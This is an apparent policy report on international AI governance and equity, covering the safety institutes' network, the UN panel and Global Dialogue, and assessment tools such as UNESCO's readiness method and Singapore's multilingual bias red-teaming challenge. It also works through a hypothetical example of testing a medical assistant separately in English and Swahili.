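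The network's members compare methods so that a test result in Singapore means the same thing as one in London. The network doesn't regulate anyone. Membership gives a country with few evaluators an inexpensive way to learn from people who have examined many models. Kenya has also contributed by taking part in the network's joint multilingual test, which included Swahili.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which the network's members agree, including that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures. Singapore led much of the multilingual work, so the principle can't be credited to Kenya alone.

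The network finished its first guidance document in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes four subjects in it:

- choosing objectives and benchmarks
- making results comparable
- drawing out a model's full abilities
- running and recording tests

Language isn't one of the four. Singapore, Canada and France each published a paper alongside the guidance. The papers cover testing whole AI systems, what evaluators should disclose, and what to test first when resources are short. The last would be especially useful to a small institute.

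American influence on the guidance is easier to trace. The guidance builds on a document from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute. NIST (2026) said the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of its institute's own efforts, and that the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Any member may do that, but the United States has far more staff to draft documents, so Kenya's equal seat doesn't give it an equal share of the writing.

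The gap is wider at the fourth level. In 2024 the American institute made testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. The agreements are with one government rather than with the network, so Kenya's membership doesn't give it the same access.

India has its own institute but is not in the network. IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, describes a "hub and spoke" model, in which a central body works with universities, start-ups, industry and ministries. Its stated aim is AI safety research that is "relevant to the developing world". This model suits a country with many strong universities and lets Indian researchers choose their own subjects. But Indian evaluators have no vote on the network's guidance, which other countries may come to treat as the standard.

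At the New Delhi summit, the working group on safe and trusted AI proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of tests and tools for the Global South. The summit's declaration recognises a "Trusted AI Commons" with much the same purpose, and it seems to be the same project without the word "safety". If it includes good tests in Indian languages, it could matter more to users than India's absence from the network. A research network for the Global South also launched at the summit.

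### The UN's scientific panel

Within two years, the UN had created two of the bodies its advisers proposed in September 2024. AI4D (2026), a research programme on AI for development, reported that the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel in February 2026. The members came from a search across 140 countries and represent all five UN regions. At most two may share a nationality or an employer. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate.

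Regional balance on the UN panel may have affected what it studies. The panel's first report has sections on human rights and democracy, the environment, culture and child safety, while the *International AI Safety Report* leaves discrimination and most environmental harm to other work. Bengio led both, so the chair can't explain the difference. The panel's mandate probably explains more of it than regional balance does, but the General Assembly wrote that mandate, and most of the Assembly's members are developing countries.

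The panel still covered frontier risk despite its wider scope. Tanner and colleagues report that the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The panel also documented links between severe mental health harm and chatbots that flatter their users. Both kinds of concern fit fairly easily in one report because a scientific panel's report has more room than a summit declaration.

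The panel's influence on conduct is indirect at best. Its co-chairs chose not to recommend any policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. That makes the report harder for Washington or Beijing to dismiss, but a minister from Malawi can quote the panel only on how serious a problem is, not on what a developer should do about it. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) adds that the panel found AI governance to be largely voluntary and concentrated in companies, where the fourth level is mostly decided.

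### The Global Dialogue

The first session of the Dialogue, which is open to every UN member state, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states to Geneva, according to EJIL: Talk!. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives lower figures of more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, with over 60 ministers. By that count, about 30 of the UN's 193 members sent no delegation.

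Some probably lacked staff or money. Others may have expected little from it, and the United States sent only a working-level official, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Even so, several participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought it was the first real chance for Global South governments to shape AI governance, though other participants found the session abstract.

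The main product was an 18-page summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published in September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's technology office, lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

1. AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity rather than access alone.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop and govern AI.
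3. Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout an AI system's life.
4. No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

The first two points are close to what the Group of 77 asked for. The group had warned in its statement that the next divide would be about "access to the capacity to shape technology". The third point includes human rights, which the group had left out, so the co-chairs didn't just copy the largest bloc. But the summary is a record of what two ambassadors heard, and no government voted on it or has to follow it.

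CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* says civil society groups asked for "red lines" in the summary, including bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that makes biological or nuclear threats worse. None of these bans is among the four areas. Many states use the surveillance technology that the groups want to ban, and a text meant to include every state can't easily condemn what some of them do. NYU CIC's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) similarly argues that universal membership gives the Dialogue legitimacy but makes substantive agreement harder.

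Narrower technical proposals may get further. Costa Rica suggested a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, with shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and multilingual evaluation methods. A start-up in San José could then use the same product documentation in Brazil and Kenya. Chatham House thinks measures like these are possible even when relations between the major powers are bad, but accepts that the process can't place binding limits on the United States or China.

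The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* announces the second session for 3–4 May 2027 in New York, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. They have a harder job than their predecessors. According to NYU CIC's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), they must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These understandings would be the first text from the Dialogue that states themselves have to accept. They may also be the last, because the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, while the scientific panel's runs for three years.

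### A fund without money

The advisory body also recommended a global fund for AI and a network of centres to build capacity. Both have moved more slowly than the panel and the Dialogue. *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (Schoemaker, 2026) reports that more than 20 countries have nominated centres for the network. The fund, with a target of $3 billion, was still a proposal in September 2026.

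It is telling that the report and the two-day meeting came first, since they cost rich governments very little. The proposed $3 billion is also modest. Divided equally among the Group of 77's more than 130 members, it would give each a one-time payment of a little over $20 million. That could pay for a good team of evaluators for several years, but not for the computing power to train a frontier model. The Kigali summit proposed a far larger Africa AI Fund of $60 billion, but that was also only a proposal.

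Climate finance is a discouraging precedent. Rich countries promised in 2009 to provide $100 billion a year by 2020 and didn't reach that figure until 2022. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called at Geneva for commitments backed by financing and measurable progress. A reasonable first measure for the AI fund would be how much donors have paid in by the next Dialogue.

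Other sources of help come through groups led by the United States or China. Pax Silica had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, including Chile, Costa Rica and Panama. Tanner and colleagues report that after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. Signing a declaration with the United States had given them no control over the delay. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization had grown to 38 members by September, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

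### The 2027 review

The UN panel and the Dialogue both come from the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted by consensus in 2024. Governments will review the compact in September 2027, drawing partly on the results of the second Dialogue. A new Secretary-General will have taken office that January.

Schoemaker argues that the scope of the review matters more than most people realise. A narrow review would check progress only on the compact's own paragraphs, while a wide one could also examine the arrangements that have formed around it, such as Pax Silica, the Chinese organisation, the G7's code of conduct and the institutes' network. Each of these chooses its own members, and countries outside it have no right to be heard. The UN review is the only occasion when those countries could assess these arrangements on equal terms with members.

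Even if the scope were wide, the clubs could still ignore the result. Schoemaker therefore proposes peer review, in which governments regularly examine one another's conduct in public, as they do on human rights at the UN. The human rights reviews have sometimes changed how states behave without any power to punish them. A ministry with three officials can't examine American export policy or China's model releases without help, so Schoemaker wants money for delegations as well as the right to take part. If the review stays narrow, states outside the clubs will keep an equal say over the UN's own programmes but get no formal chance to question the bodies that control chips, models and testing methods.

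## How equity-centred frameworks work in practice

A health ministry about to buy an AI system can't wait for a UN review to find out whether the system will be safe for all its patients. Researchers, UN agencies and governments have produced tools that could help, but some are for assessing a single AI system and others are for assessing a whole country.

| Tool | Who runs it | What it could change | Use so far |
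|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie's framework for trustworthy AI | Nobody; it advises governments, companies and donors | Who sets standards and hears complaints | Advice only |
| Reparative impact assessment | The developer, with affected communities | The design and data of one system | A proposal with an invented case |
| Rights-centred risk management | Regulators and courts | Minimum legal protections | Workshops and a submission to the UN |
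| UNESCO's readiness assessment | UNESCO and a national government | National policy | About 50 countries |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | A research centre in South Africa | Public pressure on governments | Two editions |
| Singapore's red-teaming challenge | A government agency and partner institutes | Safety tests | Held in 2024, with a second challenge in 2026 |

### Examining one AI system

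Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, set out Carnegie's framework, which looks for three sources of harm:

- **Producers decide for consumers.** The developer of a tuberculosis test chooses whether to reduce false alarms or missed cases. People in a country with few clinics might choose differently, but nobody asks them.
- **Technology behaves differently in different societies.** In India, a system for detecting welfare fraud removed 1.9 million claimants. A recheck of 200,000 cases found about 15,000 wrongful removals, yet officials had trusted the algorithm over the documents that claimants showed them.
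- **Good principles fail in practice.** An American-designed app told Kenyan herders that healthy cattle were malnourished, because its developers had trained it on heavier Western breeds. The developers could have found the reason for the error, but the herders could not.

Under the framework, technology companies would connect their regional offices, which mostly deal with sales, to the head-office teams that handle harm. Developing countries would bargain jointly with these companies, and donors would pay for local groups that can spot problems. The framework also relied heavily on the US government, which has since closed its main aid agency and revoked the executive order that the framework was meant to build on. The advice to companies and developing countries is therefore more useful today than the advice to the US government.

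Racine (2024), in *Reparative Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, offers a more detailed procedure. An ordinary impact assessment tries to predict a system's effects before release. Racine's version also tries to repair older injustices. The example is an American company testing a mental health chatbot in rural India:

1. Researchers, including librarians and archivists, study the area's history and the harm that similar technologies have done. This helps them decide whom to consult.
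2. The people most affected help to identify possible harms. The company offers them payment, mental health support and flexible ways to take part.
3. A trust controlled by the community decides how the company may use local data.
4. The company keeps checking the chatbot after release, using measures that reflect local values.
5. The company provides redress, for instance scholarships, computing power or support for local AI research.

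The data trust would give villagers real power, since they could refuse to share their data. But Racine doesn't give them a veto over the launch, which critics of token consultation would ask for. The suggested redress would benefit the community as a whole, but a scholarship for someone else wouldn't provide the medical care or compensation needed by a patient who followed dangerous advice.

The idea was still a proposal when Racine presented it at a UN internet governance meeting in December 2024, according to Digital Watch's *DC-DNSI* (2024). A related method has been tested more in practice. The toolkit from Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* draws on 18 months of pilots and calls for developers to meet the people most affected before they put a system into use. But *Assembling Accountability* (2023) warns that the impacts assessors measure don't always capture the harm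 people experience, so developers could hold these meetings and still end up with the wrong measurements. For example, the chatbot might score well on speed and politeness even if villagers worried that their neighbours would find out they had used it.

Rights-centred risk management starts from the law. *Contextualising AI governance frameworks for the Global Majority* (Subramanian, Dash and Yadav, 2026) summarises discussions that an Indian university centre and the Global Network Initiative organised before the New Delhi summit. A purely risk-based regulator weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the benefits, so it might tolerate a chatbot that occasionally leaked patients' confessions if the chatbot helped enough people. A rights-based regulator would set a minimum standard of confidentiality that no benefit could outweigh.

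The speakers wanted to combine risk-based and rights-based approaches, and warned that risk-based rules often assume mature institutions that many countries lack. Rights-based rules have a similar weakness, because a right to confidentiality offers little protection without a court or regulator to enforce it. The organisers took their ideas to the UN's Global Dialogue in May 2026, where CCG and GNI (2026) suggested shared systems for reporting incidents and assessing risks. So far these are principles without steps an official could follow.

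### Assessing a country

UNESCO's readiness assessment examines whether a country's laws and institutions can carry out the organisation's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. According to the *Readiness assessment methodology*, UNESCO staff turned the recommendation into concrete indicators with help from an expert group, and divided the work between UNESCO and each government. A second tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment, accompanies the readiness assessment.

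Chile was the first country to complete UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology. UNESCO hired a Chilean consulting firm, which worked with a government ministry and completed four phases in under a year, according to Indicelatam, the website of a Latin American AI index. About 50 countries use the method, including 14 in Latin America, according to the same site. CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment* (2026) describes the launch of India's report at the New Delhi summit, and AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan began its assessment in May.

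The reports are useful for finding gaps. OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) notes that Cambodia has no final national AI strategy and that its institutions are fragmented. But UNESCO can't make the government act on these findings. The reports also partly duplicate the work of the UN Development Programme, which had completed 26 assessments by July 2026 and had 10 more under way, according to its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026). A small ministry could spend months answering two UN agencies' questions.

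The Global Index on Responsible AI doesn't need a government's cooperation. The Global Center on AI Governance, founded by Rachel Adams, recruited more than 150 researchers to collect and check evidence for the second edition, which uses over 100,000 data points. Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people* reports that the index compares 135 countries and shows enforcement lagging behind strategies and laws.

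The worst results are for governments' own use of AI in public services, including welfare, health care and policing. The EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that governments are starting to regulate private companies but often fail to disclose or oversee their own systems. Campaigners can cite this finding when a government prefers to discuss foreign companies.

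### The African Union's four kinds of risk

The African Union's 2024 strategy sorts risks by what they damage, whereas the EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by how dangerous their use is. The strategy's four classes suggest different questions about the same product, such as an app that decides who gets a loan in Kenya:

| Class of risk | A question about the lending app |
|---|---|
| Environmental | Does its data centre take water from a dry district? |
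| System-level | Does it reject women unfairly or leak customers' data? |
| Structural | Does it put loan officers out of work, or shut out people without smartphones? |
| Risks to African values | Does it shame borrowers in front of their relatives? |

Okolo and Raji connect the environmental class to a history of damage from mining in Congo and oil spills in Nigeria, mostly under companies from the Global North.

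The EU sorts AI systems into four tiers by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, as an unacceptable risk. High-risk uses, including credit scoring, have to meet detailed requirements. Limited-risk systems mainly have to disclose that they are AI, so a chatbot must tell people they are talking to a machine. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, have almost no new duties. The lending app would be high-risk because it scores people for credit, and the water its data centre used wouldn't affect its tier.

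The EU's method sets out a company's duties, while the African Union's helps a government notice harms that a list of dangerous uses would miss. An African regulator could use both by looking for harms in all four classes and then setting stricter duties for the most serious. The African Union's strategy is itself non-binding, though Okolo and Raji say it could lead to a binding regional agreement. National laws haven't filled the gap either. One of the AI bills that passed a second reading in Nigeria's lower house in December 2024 requires risk assessment but doesn't rank systems by risk.

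### Singapore's red-teaming challenge

In late 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the American non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a test of cultural bias in which people from the region devised the prompts themselves. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes four stages:

1. Experts in language, sociology and culture from nine countries discussed common stereotypes, with the categories of an American bias test as a starting point. They then voted on the three kinds of bias that mattered most in their country.
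2. The organisers wrote the rules. Participants had to behave like ordinary users rather than hackers, and earned the most points for getting a biased answer with a single prompt.
3. Trained reviewers decided whether each answer that a participant had flagged was really harmful.
4. The organisers analysed the results.

The countries were China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. In November, 54 experts met in Singapore and tested models in English and in Mandarin, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Malay, Korean, Thai or Vietnamese. In December, 308 people from seven countries took part online, and the organisers added Tamil. The four models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and Singapore's SEA-LION. Participants from each country tested three of the models, which were given code names.

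In the discussions, experts from India put caste, which the American test does not include, first among their concerns. Experts from Vietnam described prejudice against the young rather than the old.

The November results were worse outside English:

| | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that participants flagged | 829 | 1,380 |
| Answers that reviewers confirmed as biased | 408 (49.2%) | 927 (67.2%) |

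Participants got 86% of the confirmed answers with a single prompt. One participant asked for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drinker an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, matching local stereotypes. A reader who didn't know those stereotypes might have seen nothing wrong.

The percentages don't show how often ordinary users get biased answers, because they cover only answers that a participant had already flagged. The gap between languages is also uncertain. Participants were probably better at devising prompts in their own languages, and some of the gap could come from stricter reviewers, since people connected with IMDA scored the English answers while each country's own reviewer scored the regional-language ones.

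Some prompts also forced the model to choose. A Korean participant asked whether a person from Seoul, Jeolla or Gyeongsang was the prettiest and begged for a single answer. The model chose Seoul, the first option listed. IMDA suspects that models may simply pick the first option in such questions.

The organisers, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, argue in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) that other countries can copy the method and that the data is useful for building automatic tests. The method has already spread to another subject. According to a summary that accompanies Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a 2026 challenge with participants from 14 countries tested AI apps for data leaks and again found inadequate protection across languages. Finding out whether the first challenge made models less biased would require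 running its prompts on newer versions.

### The network launched in Delhi

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI wants to make this kind of testing a permanent activity. Its founders are Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. At the launch in February 2026, which Digital Watch recorded, Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab announced five projects for the coming year:

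| Project | Planned result |
|---|---|
| Multilingual AI | Benchmarks for languages other than English |
| Gender and safety | A classification of gender-related harms, for use in an incident database |
| Procurement | Help for governments that buy AI |
| Evaluation methods | Better methods, first applied to AI's effects on jobs |
| Health information | Tests of whether AI tools help doctors and other health workers |

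There is little public information about their progress since then, so for now the list is a set of plans. The year Aneja mentioned ends in February 2027.

Speakers at the launch also saw obstacles. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how careful work with communities could extend to thousands of languages. The Masakhane African Language Hub works on 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. Balaraman Ravindran, from the Madras centre, said several similar networks were starting at the same time and would need to coordinate. The procurement project may matter most, because a government that buys an AI system can insist on conditions without passing a new law.

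### A health assistant in two languages

Suppose Kenya's health ministry is considering an AI assistant that answers patients' questions, and that in a trial it gives a million answers, most in English and the rest in Swahili.

| | English | Swahili | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Acceptable | 855,000 | 80,000 | 935,000 |
| Unacceptable | 45,000 | 20,000 | 65,000 |
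| Share acceptable | 95% | 80% | 93.5% |

If the contract requires 90% of answers to be acceptable, the assistant passes. But one in five Swahili answers is unacceptable, compared with one in twenty English answers. Swahili accounts for 10% of all answers and about 31% of the unacceptable ones (20,000 ÷ 65,000). This disparity has little effect on the overall average because so few of the answers are in Swahili.

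The ministry could choose a different rule:

| Rule | What the company has to do before release |
|---|---|
| At least 90% on average | Nothing more |
| At least 90% in every language | Cut unacceptable Swahili answers from 20,000 to 10,000, or release only the English version |
| No more than 5 points between languages | Raise Swahili to 90%, or let English get worse |
| No dangerous advice in listed emergencies | Pass a separate test in both languages, whatever the averages |
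| Reparative assessment | Let Swahili-speaking patients help to define "acceptable", and agree on redress |

The second rule is a disaggregated threshold, which each group has to pass separately. It is better than the third, which a company could meet by making the English answers worse. The fourth is closest to rights-centred risk management, because good answers elsewhere can't make up for a failure. The existing frameworks would require less than most of these rules. The African Union's strategy would class the gap as a system-level risk but wouldn't stop the release. The EU's AI Act could treat the assistant as high-risk if it counted as a medical device, and might make the company describe how the assistant performs for particular groups. But the Act sets no minimum score for each language. UNESCO's readiness assessment and the Global Index don't decide whether a product can go on sale.

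Setting a threshold for each language can also conflict with reducing the total number of bad answers. A gain of one percentage point in English would prevent 9,000 bad answers, while the same gain in Swahili would prevent only 1,000. If both cost the same, a company that wanted the fewest bad answers would improve English first. The argument for starting with Swahili is that its speakers face four times the risk. Improving Swahili may also cost less, since the first improvements in a neglected language are often the easiest.

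Releasing only the English version also has a drawback, because patients who don't speak English would lose the 80,000 acceptable answers along with the 20,000 bad ones. Some might prefer the flawed assistant to no medical advice at all. If the ministry can find enough nurses, a better solution would be to release the assistant in English and send Swahili questions to a nurse until its Swahili answers improve.

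Even an assistant that passed in both languages could be dangerous for some patients. Suppose the company raises the share of acceptable Swahili answers to 90%, and 10,000 of the Swahili questions are about pregnancy. If 54% of the pregnancy answers and 94% of the others are acceptable, the overall share is still 90%. At the Delhi launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the realistic example of "waters have broken", which becomes something like "thrown away water" when translated literally from some local languages. An assistant could therefore miss a medical emergency.

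The test also counts all unacceptable answers equally. If 1% of the unacceptable English answers and 10% of the unacceptable Swahili ones were dangerous, English speakers would receive 450 dangerous answers and Swahili speakers would receive 2,000, or 82% of the total.

The ministry couldn't read a million answers, so it would have to judge a sample. A sample of 1,000 that matched actual use would include only 100 Swahili answers. With a score of 90%, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way, so the ministry couldn't tell whether Swahili had passed. Judging 1,000 Swahili answers would reduce the margin to about 2 points. The sample would still leave out people who speak only Dholuo or Somali, which the assistant doesn't offer.

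### Who pays and who enforces

Equity-centred tools need a lot of work from people who are often unpaid. Anthony and colleagues point out that the technology world expects communities to donate language data for the public good, even data that Indigenous people have built up over generations. Racine adds that repeated consultation can burden people, especially on subjects such as mental health, and that offering payment is one way to reduce this burden.

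For one product, paying people properly is affordable. If two Swahili speakers each spent three minutes on each of 1,000 answers, the work would take 100 hours. Doing the same in a thousand languages would take 100,000 hours for every round of testing, which is why Crampton's question is hard. Reviewing the answers was the hardest part of IMDA's project in Singapore, and IMDA wished it had used more than one reviewer for the regional languages.

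Country scores have a different problem, because finding a policy document is easier than checking whether anyone follows it. Nigeria ranks 38th in the world and first in Africa in the 2026 Global Index. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress* (2026) says the country earned recognition for its work on AI literacy and children's rights, and cites commitments in Nigeria's national strategy. But a commitment to teach people about AI doesn't show that they have learned about it. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (2024) acknowledges this problem in its first lesson, that "AI governance does not translate into responsible AI".

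Readiness reports can also miss how well laws protect people in practice. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* credits the country with strong data protection and cybersecurity laws. But since 2022 its government has repeatedly renewed a state of emergency that suspends some legal rights, so a review of its AI laws may reveal little about how well they protect someone the police suspect.

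A high cybersecurity ranking doesn't show that a country is safe. At the 2024 internet governance meeting, the Brazilian law professor Luca Belli said that Brazil ranked third in the Americas on a UN cybersecurity index, partly because it had adopted so many rules. It was also among the three most attacked countries in the world. Frequent attacks don't prove that a country's defences are weak, since criminals prefer large economies, but Belli called Brazil's implementation "very patchy".

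Most of these tools also lack any means of enforcement. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant said at the Delhi launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe". An assessment can have force if the law requires one, as when Kenya's High Court stopped the government's digital identity card. Procurement can also create a penalty. The health ministry could withhold payment until the system passed in Swahili, and repeat the test every six months. It would need its own testers or an independent laboratory, because a company testing its own system has an incentive to score it leniently.

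Publishing the results would help buyers in other countries. According to CADE, the Tech Global Institute has asked the UN's Dialogue to support compulsory disclosure of failure rates by language and gender, as well as regional AI auditing units. One audit of a widely used model could then serve a dozen ministries, although each would still have to test for local conditions.

The most serious gap is the lack of evidence that any of these tools reduces harm. Singapore's challenge measured bias once, and the country assessments measure laws and institutions. Data & Society has piloted its method, but even a successful pilot would not show that AI systems injure fewer people. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that AI's harms in developing countries are under-documented, and it proposed that the New Delhi summit commission a report on the benefits and risks of systems already in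 use in those countries.

Kenya's ministry could produce better evidence by introducing the assistant gradually, choosing at random which counties first get a version that has passed in every language while the others keep their existing services. Comparing missed emergencies and delayed treatment in the two groups would show whether the tested assistant was safer than no assistant. To find out whether the Swahili threshold itself helped, the ministry would have to compare this version with one that had passed only on average, which it couldn't ethically give patients once it knew about the gap. It could instead run the company's earlier and later versions on the same recorded questions and have doctors judge which answers would have put a patient in danger.
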